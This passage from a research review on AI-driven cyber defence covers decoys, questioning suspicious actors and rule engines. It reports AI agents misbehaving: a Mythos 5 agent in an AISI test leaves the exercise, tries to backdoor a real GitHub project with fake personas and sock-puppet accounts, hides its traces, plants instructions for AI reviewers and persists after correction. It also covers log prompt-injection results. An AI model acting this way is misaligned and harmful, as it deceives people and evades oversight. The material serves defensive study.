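Other systems try to keep the agent busy somewhere harmless. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first tested decoys that stayed the same throughout an attack. On average, these affected fewer than a fifth of an agent's steps, because the agents noticed inconsistencies and moved on. AgentSnare instead builds its decoy as the agent explores. If the agent asks for a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model generates it. Ordinary software then checks that the file agrees with everything the agent has already seen.

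AgentSnare absorbed 49.9% of the agents' actions in tests with four attacking models and 15 web applications. Of the agents' claims of success, 89.5% rested on decoy evidence. No agent compromised a real target in three attempts at each of the 60 model-application pairs. However, the real target remained reachable throughout, so its safety depended on the agent pursuing the decoy instead.

AgentTrap, which places fake entry points beside the vulnerable one, had a smaller effect. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentTrap reduced successful attacks from 95.8% to 79.2%.

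Roh and colleagues' own system doesn't rely on the attacker's preference. It works in four steps:

1. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, predicts where attackers will strike, and plans fake pages and honeytokens.
2. A router, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, watches each visitor.
3. If a visitor uses a honeytoken, opens a decoy or attacks a predicted weak point, the router marks it as an attacker.
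4. The router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application.

The researchers tested it against Claude Opus 4.8 and the ARTEX attack program. The numbers in the table are tasks.

| Attacker | Real site compromised, no defence | Real site compromised, with defence | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
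| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The 20 new tasks are the fairest test because the researchers designed the decoys while watching Opus attack the first 40. Nine of the 40 defended ARTEX tasks had no valid run. The router typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, within half a minute. In many runs, ARTEX found a working attack but used it on the copy. Planning cost about $2 per application.

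The comparison was with no defence, so it doesn't show that moving an attacker is better than blocking it. One possible advantage of moving it is that an attacker who believes it is succeeding has less reason to switch accounts the way the attackers did in Microsoft's encryption case. The attacker's connection was also identified to the router in advance. On a real network, an attacker could change its address and start again as an unknown visitor.

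An isolated copy could limit the harm an actor does while the defender asks an honest question. If a defender moves the suspected thief in the running example to a copy filled with fake customer records, the harm per minute falls almost to zero, and the defender can spend an hour reaching the account's owner. But if the actor is a real billing backup, it will spend that hour backing up fake data. Roh and colleagues' router never returns a visitor to the real site, so a system owner would have to add a way back.

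### Attackers that recognise decoys

Attackers who can edit an AI agent's instructions can prepare it for deception by listing clues that identify honeypots. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test of Rouxii, an AI agent for security testing, which correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included such a list and in 19% when they didn't. Unpublished honeypots may be harder to spot, since the list won't include their clues.

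Developers have also trained models to resist injected text. In the Shibboleth experiment, every agent that met the prompt injection recognised it as one during the attack. In 12 of the 21 runs where the machine's name hadn't already exposed it as a decoy, the agent went on to call the whole machine a trap. Planted instructions can thus expose the other decoys around them. By contrast, no agent treated the request built into the protocol as hostile during the attack.

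An attacker that recognises one decoy can still fall for another. ARTEX reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs, and in five of those 30 it dismissed something else as a decoy in the same report. Opus 4.8 never submitted a fake secret in 80 defended runs. Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts, but neither had been taught a procedure for detecting honeypots.

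An attacker that avoids suspected decoys may also avoid real systems that resemble them, so a defender could benefit from making real systems look a little like honeypots.

### Choosing between honest and deceptive contact

Deception works on actors that would ignore a warning, and it greatly reduced successful attacks in the experiments above. Honest contact works better on harmless actors, which can explain themselves or leave. A defender that doesn't yet know which kind it faces has to consider how deception would affect a harmless actor and how honest contact would affect one that ignores warnings.

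Lee and colleagues found that every message they tried disrupted legitimate tasks, though they tested this on only one model. In 117 runs, a harmless crawler that followed links through Roh and colleagues' applications was never sent to the copy. But the crawler didn't log in, search or upload anything, so this is weak evidence that real customers wouldn't be sent there.

Placement probably matters as much as wording. Lee and colleagues put their messages on ordinary pages, where every visitor would encounter them, but they suggest limiting the messages to sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. Mantis restricts its text further, showing it only to an actor that has already exploited a decoy.

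Deception may also teach agents to distrust genuine notices. This is an inference from how agents reacted to the planted text in the Shibboleth experiment. Those agents were attackers, and the experiment didn't test whether a supplier's agent would later ignore a real notice. But if defenders often disguise traps as official messages, controllers have good reason to tell their agents to ignore all such messages.

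To reduce this risk, an owner should never plant text that copies the format of a genuine notice, such as the openly published Recuse Signal. A honeytoken is safer in this respect because it gives the agent no instructions, and an agent that does only its own job never has to use it.

The order also matters, because asking the actor a direct question reveals that the defender has noticed it, while planting a honeytoken doesn't. In the night-time case, the defender could plant a fake password near the customer records while contacting the account's owner through a separate channel. If the harm per minute is high, the defender should contain the account first, even though this may alert the actor.

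## How an adversary exploits the defender's questions

An open question gives the actor time to carry on, tells it that the defender has noticed, and invites it to send text back. A harmless actor needs all three to explain itself, but an adversary can exploit each one.

Much of the evidence comes from one incident in July 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one agent, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, went outside the exercise and tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, into approving the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given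 the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Willison considers the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. Humans challenged the agent, so the case shows how an agent responds to a challenge but not how well an automated defender would cope.

### Stalling while data leaves

An actor can stall by asking what the question means, promising an answer soon, or answering only part of it. Suppose the defender restarts a five-minute clock after every reply. In the running example, where a thief does $2,000 of harm a minute, each reply costs the company another $10,000. Waiting stops being worthwhile in that example after about 37 minutes, so the defender can justify no more than seven waits.

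In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that illustrates what an intruder can do with extra time. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002, which used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one example in which Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort a database, and a person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. An intruder who stalled a defender for half an hour would gain enough time for a quarter of a two-hour extraction.

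The order of the steps also matters, because Claude created a new account for later use before it downloaded the data. A defender that waited until the download and then revoked only the original login would leave the intruder a way back in. Anthropic doesn't describe any victim questioning the agents, so the campaign shows only how much an intruder could gain by stalling.

The Mythos 5 agent came closer to stalling. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. When people objected, it denied wrongdoing, posted revised code and used a second account to support the first. The maintainer ended the discussion by closing the request.

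A defender can end a discussion the same way, with a deadline that no reply extends. If it contains the actor before asking questions, the adversary gains much less by stalling. The defender can still grant the single extension described earlier as a safe concession, but only while the actor remains contained.

### Claiming to be an authorised tester

A hired tester leaves the same traces as a thief, so a thief has good reason to claim to be a tester. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid harmful work, but Claude carried out the tasks until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

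The operators made this claim to the model they were using, not to a victim's defender. But a defender built on a language model could make the same mistake, especially if it judged each request separately. The defender should judge the session as a whole and check the claim with the company's test contact.

An actor can also sincerely claim authorisation it does not have. In July, Anthropic (2026) disclosed three breaches that occurred during tests, and it has since added a fourth incident, from January 2026. A model in such an incident could truthfully tell a defender that it was taking part in a security test, even though the system's owner had never agreed to one.

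The Mythos 5 agent may have made a similar mistake. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which the agent judged GitHub more likely to be "genuinely real", but it apparently still concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. In August, AISI was still unsure what the agent had believed.

Correcting such an agent may not stop it. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a follow-up in which AISI repeatedly gave Mythos 5 information that its targets were real people unrelated to the evaluation. The model often acknowledged that it might cause harm but carried on. Other models may be more likely to stop when corrected. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other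 models. However, the replays did not measure how the models responded to correction.

The defender should therefore ask who authorised the work and which systems the authorisation covers. If the answer doesn't include the system in question, the defender shouldn't let the actor continue just because it is sincere.

### Learning that the defender has noticed

A student at the University of Texas at Dallas warned the maintainer that the proposed code was malicious. The agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (quoted in Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). AISI reports that the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The agent also used a second account to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos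 5 agent* (2026).

A direct question to an intruder could prompt the same behaviour. Before asking, the defender should copy the relevant logs to a place the intruder can't reach and start watching related accounts. The question should not reveal which alarm went off.

Sending routine questions to randomly chosen sessions does little to disguise the real ones. Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 50% chance that the defender has noticed, and knows that the defender questions every session it suspects plus 1% of the others. An intruder who receives a question should raise that estimate to about 99%. Questioning 20% of the other sessions would only lower the figure to about 83%, and would bother thousands of harmless users every night.

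### Mapping the defender's thresholds

An intruder can also learn how much activity the defender tolerates by increasing it gradually. Suppose the defender sends a question whenever an account copies more than 1,000 records a minute. The intruder copies 100 a minute, then 200, then 300, and so on until a question arrives. It then uses a second stolen account to copy 999 a minute, taking a million records in about 17 hours without prompting another question.

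*REGARD* (Panigrahi, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), a paper on rules for automated defenders, mentions that attackers may want to provoke a response to test a system, but it doesn't measure how well this works. The Mythos 5 agent did something similar with human reviewers. The Hacker News reports that it went through three versions of its malicious code, replacing each one after someone caught it. Every objection showed the agent that its latest disguise had failed, and a detailed objection would also have shown why.

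An owner can make the threshold harder to exploit by varying it. If the defender picks a new value between 500 and 1,000 at random each night, an intruder who wants to be certain of avoiding it has to stay under 500, and the theft takes about 33 hours. This is a modest improvement, and a daily limit helps much more because copying slowly doesn't get round it. If an account may read only 20,000 unfamiliar records a day, one account needs 50 days to take a million. An intruder with several accounts could split the copying among them, so the owner should also set a limit for the database table.

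Harmless jobs can hit these limits too. An engineer moving the whole customer database in one night would need to register the job beforehand.

### Forging the source

An adversary can take over another party's machine or account so that its activity appears to come from that party. The defender may then question or block the wrong party. Thubron, in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*, reports that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in AISI's exercise broke into a GitHub account that another AI agent had created. Anyone who traced later activity to that account might have blamed the agent that created it. The incident did not involve tricking a defender into striking an outsider, but it shows that an agent can take over an identity it could use to do so.

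Blue-17, a fictional NATO agent, wiped its partner Blue-23 after one badly signed message. An enemy could easily trick Blue-17 into doing this by sending such a message in Blue-23's name.

A question can expose the simplest forgeries. The defender sends a random number to the address that the activity seems to come from and asks the actor to return it. An actor that only pretends to be at that address never receives the number. An intruder who has taken over a machine there does receive it, so a correct reply doesn't show whether the machine's owner is responsible.

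To limit the damage, the defender should act on the suspicious session within its owner's systems and leave the apparent source alone. A failed signature should never justify a stronger response against the party whose name is on the message. Even a narrow response can hurt a third party, for instance if the session belongs to the company's payroll supplier, so the defender should be able to reverse the response quickly.

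An adversary could trigger thousands of alarms in a supplier's name so that the defender floods the supplier with questions and the supplier misses the one that matters. A defender can prevent this by combining related alarms into one case and limiting how many questions it sends each recipient per hour.

### Planting instructions in a reply

A language model that reads an adversary's reply is open to prompt injection, which some defenders also use against attackers. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agent security, calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse", meaning that the system fails to keep instructions separate from data. iTnews reports that the Mythos 5 agent tried to exploit this weakness by planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools that might review its work.

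An intruder can feed misleading text to a defender before being asked anything, because security logs record text that the intruder chose, such as attempted usernames. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how easily such text misleads a language model that helps security staff. They gave GPT-4o-mini sets of 200 invented log entries, 120 of which described attacks, and added misleading text to the attack entries. The model had to label each entry in one task and summarise it in another. For each task, the table shows which kind of misleading text worked best when the model had no defence, and how well the same kind worked under three defences.

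| Defence | Attacks labelled harmless after a false claim of authority | Summaries that hid or played down the attack after text imitating the log's format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags marking log text as untrusted | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and a fixed choice of outputs | 33% | 38% |

No defence in the experiment stopped both attacks. With 120 attack entries per test, the gap between 15% and 22% could be chance, but the gap between 15% and 33% probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang say fixed outputs did poorly because the restriction applies only after the model has read the false claim. On a third task, which was to recommend a response, the best attack led the model to advise doing nothing in 39% of cases without a defence and 20% with fixed outputs.

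Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never made GPT-4o-mini label an attack harmless, although a simulated analyst calibrated on older studies had predicted they would work 92% of the time. An owner therefore has to test the model it uses, since a newer one might do better or worse than GPT-4o-mini. The test also used artificial logs, and the attacker couldn't see the model's output and try again.

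A defender that asks questions may face a harder version of this problem, because an adversary can adjust each message after seeing how the defender responds. The most effective attack on labelling was a false claim of authority, and a defender invites such claims when it asks who approved the activity. Filtering out every claim of authority would also remove the honest answers.

In the running example, asking stopped being worthwhile once about 21% of hostile actors could get through by replying falsely. If false replies worked as often as false claims did in this experiment, only the 15% result would be below that threshold. The comparison is rough because labelling a log entry is a different task from judging a reply.

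### Testing the protections

An owner can combine six protections for the channel through which replies arrive. Each of them makes life harder for some harmless actors.

| Protection | Cost to a harmless actor that answers late or badly |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of messages | An engineer who misunderstands the question gets the same wording again, so every message should include a way to reach a person |
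| A hard time limit | The defender stops the billing backup even if its owner is already typing an answer |
| Replies count only as evidence | A true but vague explanation may change nothing |
| Verification through a separate channel | The actor stays suspended until someone picks up the phone, perhaps in the morning |
| No reply can widen access | An engineer repairing a fault has to request extra permissions in the usual way |
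| One component reads replies and another acts | A true answer in an unexpected form may count as no answer |

Fixed messages keep the defender from revealing anything that its owner didn't write, but they don't limit what the adversary can send back. An adversary can also prepare an answer to a question that never changes. The right answer should therefore depend on something the adversary can't easily look up, such as a job number that the company issues for each night's work.

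A hard time limit caps the loss only if the adversary can't reset it by switching accounts, as the Mythos 5 agent considered doing with a new identity. The defender should therefore attach the deadline to the data at risk as well as to the account. It should also choose a countermeasure it can undo if a late answer shows the actor is harmless. In the running example, 14% of all cases involve a harmless actor that misses the deadline. Revoking those actors' credentials at $50,000 each would average $7,000 across all cases, while a $3,000 suspension would average $420.

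An acceptable answer is weaker evidence that a party is not hostile if adversaries can easily give it. In the running example, adversaries give an acceptable answer 5% of the time, and receiving one lowers the probability of hostility from 30% to under 3%. If adversaries learn to give one 60% of the time, it lowers the probability only to about 24%. The owner should change the question once intruders have learned the answer.

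A false answer doesn't prove hostility. Anthropic found that Claude often exaggerated and sometimes invented results when reporting to GTG-1002's operators, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. A supplier's agent with no hostile purpose could give an equally false account of what it had copied.

**Verification through a separate channel** is the measure best supported by a real case. The Hacker News reports that the Mythos 5 agent's second account claimed to have reviewed the code, and the first account then thanked it for its independent verification. The endorsement was worthless because the same agent controlled both accounts. The student's warning was useful because he had no connection to the agent. A defender likewise has to find its own independent witness, using contact details it held before the incident. It also shouldn't rely on email within the affected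 network, since an intruder who collects passwords, as GTG-1002 did, may be able to reply as the account's owner.

The rule against widening access should also cover access the defender has just suspended. If a reply can't add permissions but can lift a suspension, a thief whose planted instruction fools the model that reads replies could still get back to the customer records, and the company would still face the further $400,000 loss. A reply should at most start a check, and the defender should restore access only if the check succeeds.

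**Separation** works by giving the language model as little to decide as possible. One component reads the reply and copies out a few items, such as a job number and the name of the person who approved the job. A second component, which never sees the original text, checks these items against the company's records and chooses the response. The first component shouldn't decide whether the actor is harmless, because Pandey and Bhujang found that a model restricted to a few labels could still pick the wrong one. An adversary might make it copy out a false job number, but the number would also have to match an approved job for that account at that hour. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, so the arrangement's success rate is unknown. To avoid punishing a supplier for replying in the wrong form, the defender can ask once more and show an example of a valid answer, without changing the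 deadline.

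## Writing the rules so that a machine can follow them

A person can follow the instruction "Warn when time and circumstances permit," but rules for a program need to specify which measurements mean that time permits, and what to do when two instructions conflict or none applies.

### REGARD, an early rule engine

In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues published REGARD, an early prototype that turns rules of engagement into code. It builds on NATO's AICA design and sits between the component that plans a response and the one that carries it out. The planner sends REGARD each proposed action, along with its source and target. REGARD checks these against its rules and passes on the original action, a modified version or a refusal.

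| Field of a rule | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The type of threat | Flooding attack on the network |
| Source | A username or address | Any |
| Action | Create, read, update or delete, or the system's own equivalent | Open a connection |
| Scope | The resource affected | The company's name server |
| Constraint | Allow, deny, or allow and log | Deny |
| Final action | What happens instead | Close the connection |
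| Handler (optional) | Extra code for cases too complex for simple matching | None |

REGARD blocks any action that no rule allows. Panigrahi and colleagues consider this safer than listing forbidden actions, though it means more work for the experts who write the rules. But blocking a defender's action isn't always safe. If no rule allows suspending service accounts, REGARD blocks the suspension and the thief keeps copying.

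When several rules match, REGARD applies the one that most restricts the defender. In one example, a rule forbids deleting anything in the users' folder and another allows deletion in the administrator's subfolder, so REGARD forbids deletion in the subfolder too. Similarly, if one rule allowed the defender to suspend accounts and another protected the nightly backup, the defender could not suspend the backup account, even if a thief were using it.

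Panigrahi and colleagues worked through two demonstrations. On a website, two rules stopped the planner from letting anyone delete a page or read the administrators' pages. On a network, two rules blocked new firewall rules and connections to a name server. They ran only the network demonstration as code, with one input. The planner proposed letting an outside address connect to the name server, and REGARD closed the connection.

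All four rules forbid actions that REGARD would have refused by default. In the demonstration code, the default response is also to close the connection, so the result would have been the same without the rules. The demonstration shows that software can match a proposed action to a rule, but not that the rules make a defender behave better.

The paper describes a class of actions that need a person's confirmation, but the constraint field has no value for that class. The paper also has no rule for contacting the actor. The format could probably express such a rule, since an owner could write one that replaces "isolate this machine" with "ask the machine's owner".

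### What came after REGARD

The closest successor, *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026), borrows from self-driving cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions, such as on motorways in daylight. It defines a defender's authority as a list of permitted combinations of asset, time, data sensitivity and response. In its example, a defender may isolate a test machine without human approval but needs two people's approval to revoke a production account.

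The defender is always in one of four states: it can only advise, it can take reversible actions, it can take high-impact actions that someone has authorised beforehand and will review afterwards, or it halts.

Kang and colleagues mention contact with the actor only as a fallback. In one of their scenarios, a clock drifts after maintenance and many users' time-based login codes fail at once. The defender mistakes this for an attack and revokes every credential in the organisation. Kang and colleagues would remove the defender's power to do this and have it use milder responses during maintenance, such as limiting the rate of logins or requiring a session to authenticate again. That check would need something other than a time-based code, because those codes were already failing.

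*ElephantBroker* (2026) also describes a demand for proof, made by a guard that checks an AI agent's actions. The guard can return "require evidence", meaning the agent must prove its claim before going ahead. A defender would need proof from an outsider rather than from an agent it supervises.

The clearest rules for making contact first are in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which covers a language model that directs a military checkpoint's equipment. The system must identify unknown people and vehicles before escalating, try de-escalation before containment or force, and keep monitoring if their intent is unclear. A checkpoint system can stay at a distance from a vehicle while questioning its occupants, but a network defender often has to contain an intruder before communicating.

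### An illustrative rule set

The following rules are an illustration, and nobody has tested them. They use four inputs:

- **Confidence:** the probability that the actor is hostile.
- **Harm rate:** the loss per minute if it is.
- **Reversibility and reach:** whether the defender can undo the response within an hour with little lasting damage, and whether the effects stay on the owner's systems. The table calls a response that meets both conditions "light".
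- **Verified channel:** contact details, recorded before the incident, for someone who can confirm or deny the activity.

| Output | Condition | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Confidence of at least 3%, harm rate of at least $1,000 a minute, and containment is light | The owner, in advance |
| Query | Confidence of at least 3% and a verified channel exists | The owner, in advance, with fixed wording |
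| Wait | After every query, for 15 minutes that no reply can extend | The owner, in advance |
| Escalate to a human | No verified channel, no confirmed answer in time, an answer that doesn't cover the activity, or a response that isn't light | The person on call decides |
| Act | Confidence of at least 90% and the countermeasure is light | The owner, in advance |

Below 3% confidence, the defender only logs the activity, roughly as the earlier break-even calculation suggests. It can contain the activity and send a query at the same time. If someone on a verified channel confirms that the activity is authorised, the defender lifts the containment. It may never act on other people's systems, even with the on-call person's approval.

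If no reply comes within the 15 minutes, the defender contains the session and escalates by default. It keeps the session suspended, or suspends it then if suspension is a light response, and calls the on-call person. If that person doesn't answer either, the defender leaves the suspension in place and does nothing stronger.

In the night-time scenario, suppose the defender's confidence is 30% and the harm rate is $2,000 a minute. The defender suspends the session within seconds and asks the account's owner, the contact for security tests, and the supplier's emergency contact.

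| Actor | Answers within 15 minutes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | Nobody recognises the activity | The person on call finds a login from an unfamiliar address and revokes the password |
| Hired tester | The test contact confirms the action and says the plan allows it | The defender lifts the suspension |
| Faulty script | The account's owner is asleep, and the others don't recognise the activity | The person on call finds the changed setting, corrects it and restarts the backup |
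| Supplier's AI agent | The supplier recognises its agent but says the job covers only invoices | The supplier stops the agent, and the person on call restores access to the billing tables |

With the query, the defender clears the tester within minutes and finds the supplier's agent, but can't tell the thief from the script. Even if the account's owner had woken up, they would have said that no job should be reading customer records, which would be true in both cases. The script is protected because the defender only suspended it, so its credentials still work when someone finds the fault.

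"Act" never applies in these four runs. It would apply if the actor tried a planted password, because that would raise confidence from 30% to over 99%, using the earlier honeytoken figures. A hired tester might also try the password, which is one reason to limit the defender to countermeasures it can undo.

The illustrative rules fail in a case that Kang and colleagues describe. A defender sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, as ransomware does, and cuts it off. The activity is actually an approved migration to a new system, and customers lose their service. The rules could easily cause the same outage, because the owner has rated suspension as light. That rating is usually right, but it is wrong here because an engineer might confirm the migration two minutes later and lifting the suspension may still not repair the half-finished work.

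Kang and colleagues propose telling the defender about approved changes and limiting it to advice when that information is missing. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before containment. But an intruder who knew the migration schedule could attack when the defender was most restricted. An owner can reduce this risk by limiting the exception to the accounts and files that the migration uses.

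### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that an adversary can't change them through persuasion. They also give the same result for the same inputs, so after a mistake the owner can find the rule responsible and correct it.

*AgentTrust* (2026) argues against rules that match only the text of a command, because an engineer fixing a fault and a thief may use the same command to read a stored password. A model that also reads the repair tickets and the rest of the session might tell the two apart, but it might also accept a forged ticket as real.

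An agent can also satisfy a rule engine at the end of the process by offering it only options that pass and leaving out better ones, as *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) points out. If the planner never proposes a query, an engine that only approves or blocks can't add one.

In *CyberLLM* (2026), a design for defending cars, a fixed playbook chooses the core steps. A language model may then propose extra ones, preferably steps that only observe or verify, and a separate rule-based guard can block steps but can't loosen the limits. In the night-time case, the playbook would suspend the session, send the query and set the deadline, and the model could suggest other people to ask. This seems the best of these arrangements for a defender that makes contact, because an attacker who fooled the model could add a useless step but couldn't cancel the suspension.

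Another approach adjusts a trained defender's priorities during an attack. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, mix two policies:

chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under the trained policy + α × chance under the operator's priorities

Suppose the trained policy would wipe and restore a server 80% of the time, but the operator's priorities assign that action a probability of zero. With α at 0.5, the defender still does it 40% of the time. The method therefore suits preferences, such as favouring availability, but an operator who wants to forbid an action also needs a rule.

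### Human approval or pre-authorisation

CSET made the main argument for pre-authorisation in 2023, that a defender loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. CSET proposed matching autonomy to the complexity of the action and the impact of an error. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies a simple version, in which the defender may take only reversible actions by itself and must attach an undo script to each one.

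The best argument for human approval is that a person may know something the rule writers didn't anticipate, for example that the migration is tonight. But the person has to be able to answer in time. Kang and colleagues treat this as a measurable quantity, the probability that a qualified person can override the defender before a deadline. An owner can estimate it from past response times. Requiring two approvals lowers it. If two approvers each have an independent 80% chance of answering in time, the chance that both do is 64%.

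Requiring two approvals makes more sense where a wrong action is worse than a late one. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes turning military rules of engagement into clauses that a machine checks before a weapon acts. For some kinds of engagement, each designated officer would have a separate check, and every check would have to allow the use of force, so that one compromised component couldn't authorise it on its own.

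*Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, describes the same trade-off. Having a person verify every action removes the benefit of autonomy, but verifying too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed. The agenda leaves open how often people should verify.

Pre-authorisation also needs a limit on volume. Under the illustrative rules, a defender that may suspend one account without asking may also suspend a thousand, and an attacker who wants to shut a company down would try to provoke that. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) describes network-repair agents with limits on how many devices one action can affect and how often they can act. These agents are given more authority only as they prove reliable. A similar cap on suspensions per hour would improve the illustrative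 rules.

### Secret or published rules

An intruder who knows that containment starts at $1,000 a minute can try to stay below that threshold. REGARD keeps its rule database out of reach of the defender's other components, and most countries classify their military rules of engagement. An intruder can still find a secret threshold, but only by experimenting, which may expose the intruder.

The best argument for publishing the rules is that they can't influence anyone who doesn't know them. A supplier that knows its agent has 15 minutes to explain itself can put someone on call. A threat to close a connection works better if the other side can read the rule behind it. Publishing the rules also helps outsiders judge the defender. CSET found that companies' reluctance to reveal how their defensive products make decisions raises doubts about whether those products deserve trust.

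The two sides are mostly arguing about different parts of the rules. An owner can publish how the defender behaves: it suspends first, asks listed contacts, gives them a fixed time to reply and never acts on other people's systems. The owner can keep the confidence thresholds, alarm settings and maintenance schedule secret. The American Standing Rules, which are only partly public, follow a similar pattern. Some limits, such as a daily cap on the records an account may copy, work even when the intruder knows them.

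### Testing a defender that asks questions

Researchers usually test defenders in simulated networks. Mujtaba and colleagues used CybORG, a popular simulator, with networks of 16 to 61 machines. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for every compromised ordinary machine after the first and 1 point for every compromised server. It also loses 1 point for restoring a machine and 10 points when the attacker disrupts a service.

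Their defender can monitor machines, remove malware, plant decoys and restore machines, but it can't contact anyone. The program on the other side always attacks, so the score has no penalty for acting against a harmless party. Training on that score therefore doesn't teach a defender to ask before it acts.

Adding a query to the defender's actions would be awkward. The 16-machine network gives the defender 178 possible actions, and one query per machine would raise that to 194. Dotterrer and colleagues note that such agents usually have a fixed list of actions, so adding one means changing the agent's design and retraining it. They also criticise popular simulators for assuming complete knowledge of the network, when real defenders work with partial, noisy and late information. Mujtaba and colleagues' version hides part of the network from the defender, so this criticism applies less to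 it.

A test of the illustrative rules would need faulty scripts, hired testers and stray agents as well as thieves. Some contacts should answer late or not at all, and some thieves should lie. The owner would measure how often the defender suspends a harmless actor, how long it takes to restore that actor's access, and how often it restores a thief's access. Estimating the last rate takes many runs. If the defender never makes this mistake in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

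Before giving the defender any power, an owner can run it on the real network and only record what it would have done. *AgentSOC* (2026) starts its responses in this dry-run mode. A dry run would reveal some harmful suspensions, but it can't show how people would answer the defender's queries unless the defender sends them, which would mean waking engineers over activity that nobody has stopped.

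SENTINEL-RL first tests each containment measure in a replica of the network to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working name server. This test would reveal the migration problem only if the replica included the migration.

Live exercises can test the people as well. A company could hire testers to act like thieves, deliberately break a script the same week, and check whether anyone answers the phone at 2 a.m. Kang and colleagues suggest pass marks for audits that would also suit an exercise: at least 95% of the required records are available afterward, 95% of human overrides arrive within the time limit, and staff have rehearsed undoing the response. If the rehearsal fails, the defender loses its authority until it passes a new test.

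Kang and colleagues call their thresholds adjustable defaults and applied them only to two invented scenarios. Neither their paper nor the one by Panigrahi and colleagues reports a live exercise. Some evidence may come from an industry group whose 15 founding members, including CrowdStrike, plan to define and test a common operating model for security agents, according to OODA Loop's *Agentic SOC Alliance Wants To Set Rules For AI Cyber Defense*.

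### Trust and governance gaps

Dotterrer and colleagues use the term "control deficit" for the growing gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and what people can do to control them. Their agenda came from three months of weekly discussions among researchers at a US military institute, so it rests on expert judgement rather than measurement.

The agenda finds that explanations help build trust only when operators consider them relevant to their own decisions, and that too much explanation overloads people under pressure. The person on call therefore needs a short message stating what the defender suspended, how confident it is and what decision it needs from them. Research cited in the agenda also suggests that people forgive a machine's mistakes less readily than a colleague's, so a few wrong suspensions could be enough for staff to switch the defender off, even if it makes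 fewer mistakes than they do.

The agenda observes that rules of engagement, legal authorities and oversight requirements all assume that a human makes the decisions. It cites research suggesting that AI agents can sometimes follow the spirit of the law of armed conflict without a human, and it doesn't conclude that a human must approve everything. The difficulty is circular, because organisations won't deploy agents they don't trust, and policymakers can't write good rules without experience of deployed agents.

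This circular problem seems less serious for reversible responses on a company's own network, where Microsoft's defender already acts without approval. Companies can use these responses to learn how often contacts answer and how often suspensions turn out to be wrong. That experience would be much less useful for judging a military agent operating on another country's systems.

The agenda also lists responsibility for an agent's actions as an unsolved problem. Kang and colleagues offer a partial answer, a score for reviewing an incident afterwards:

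accountability score = α · (1 if the action was outside the permitted scope) + β · (1 − probability that a person could have intervened in time) + γ · (1 if a required safeguard failed)

A higher score points more strongly to the organisation that deployed the defender. In the migration case, the score comes mainly from the first term, because the organisation hadn't told the defender about the approved work. In the clock case, the second term adds to the score, because the defender revoked the credentials before asking for help. Each organisation or sector would have to set the three weights itself. The score doesn't determine who pays for the damage.
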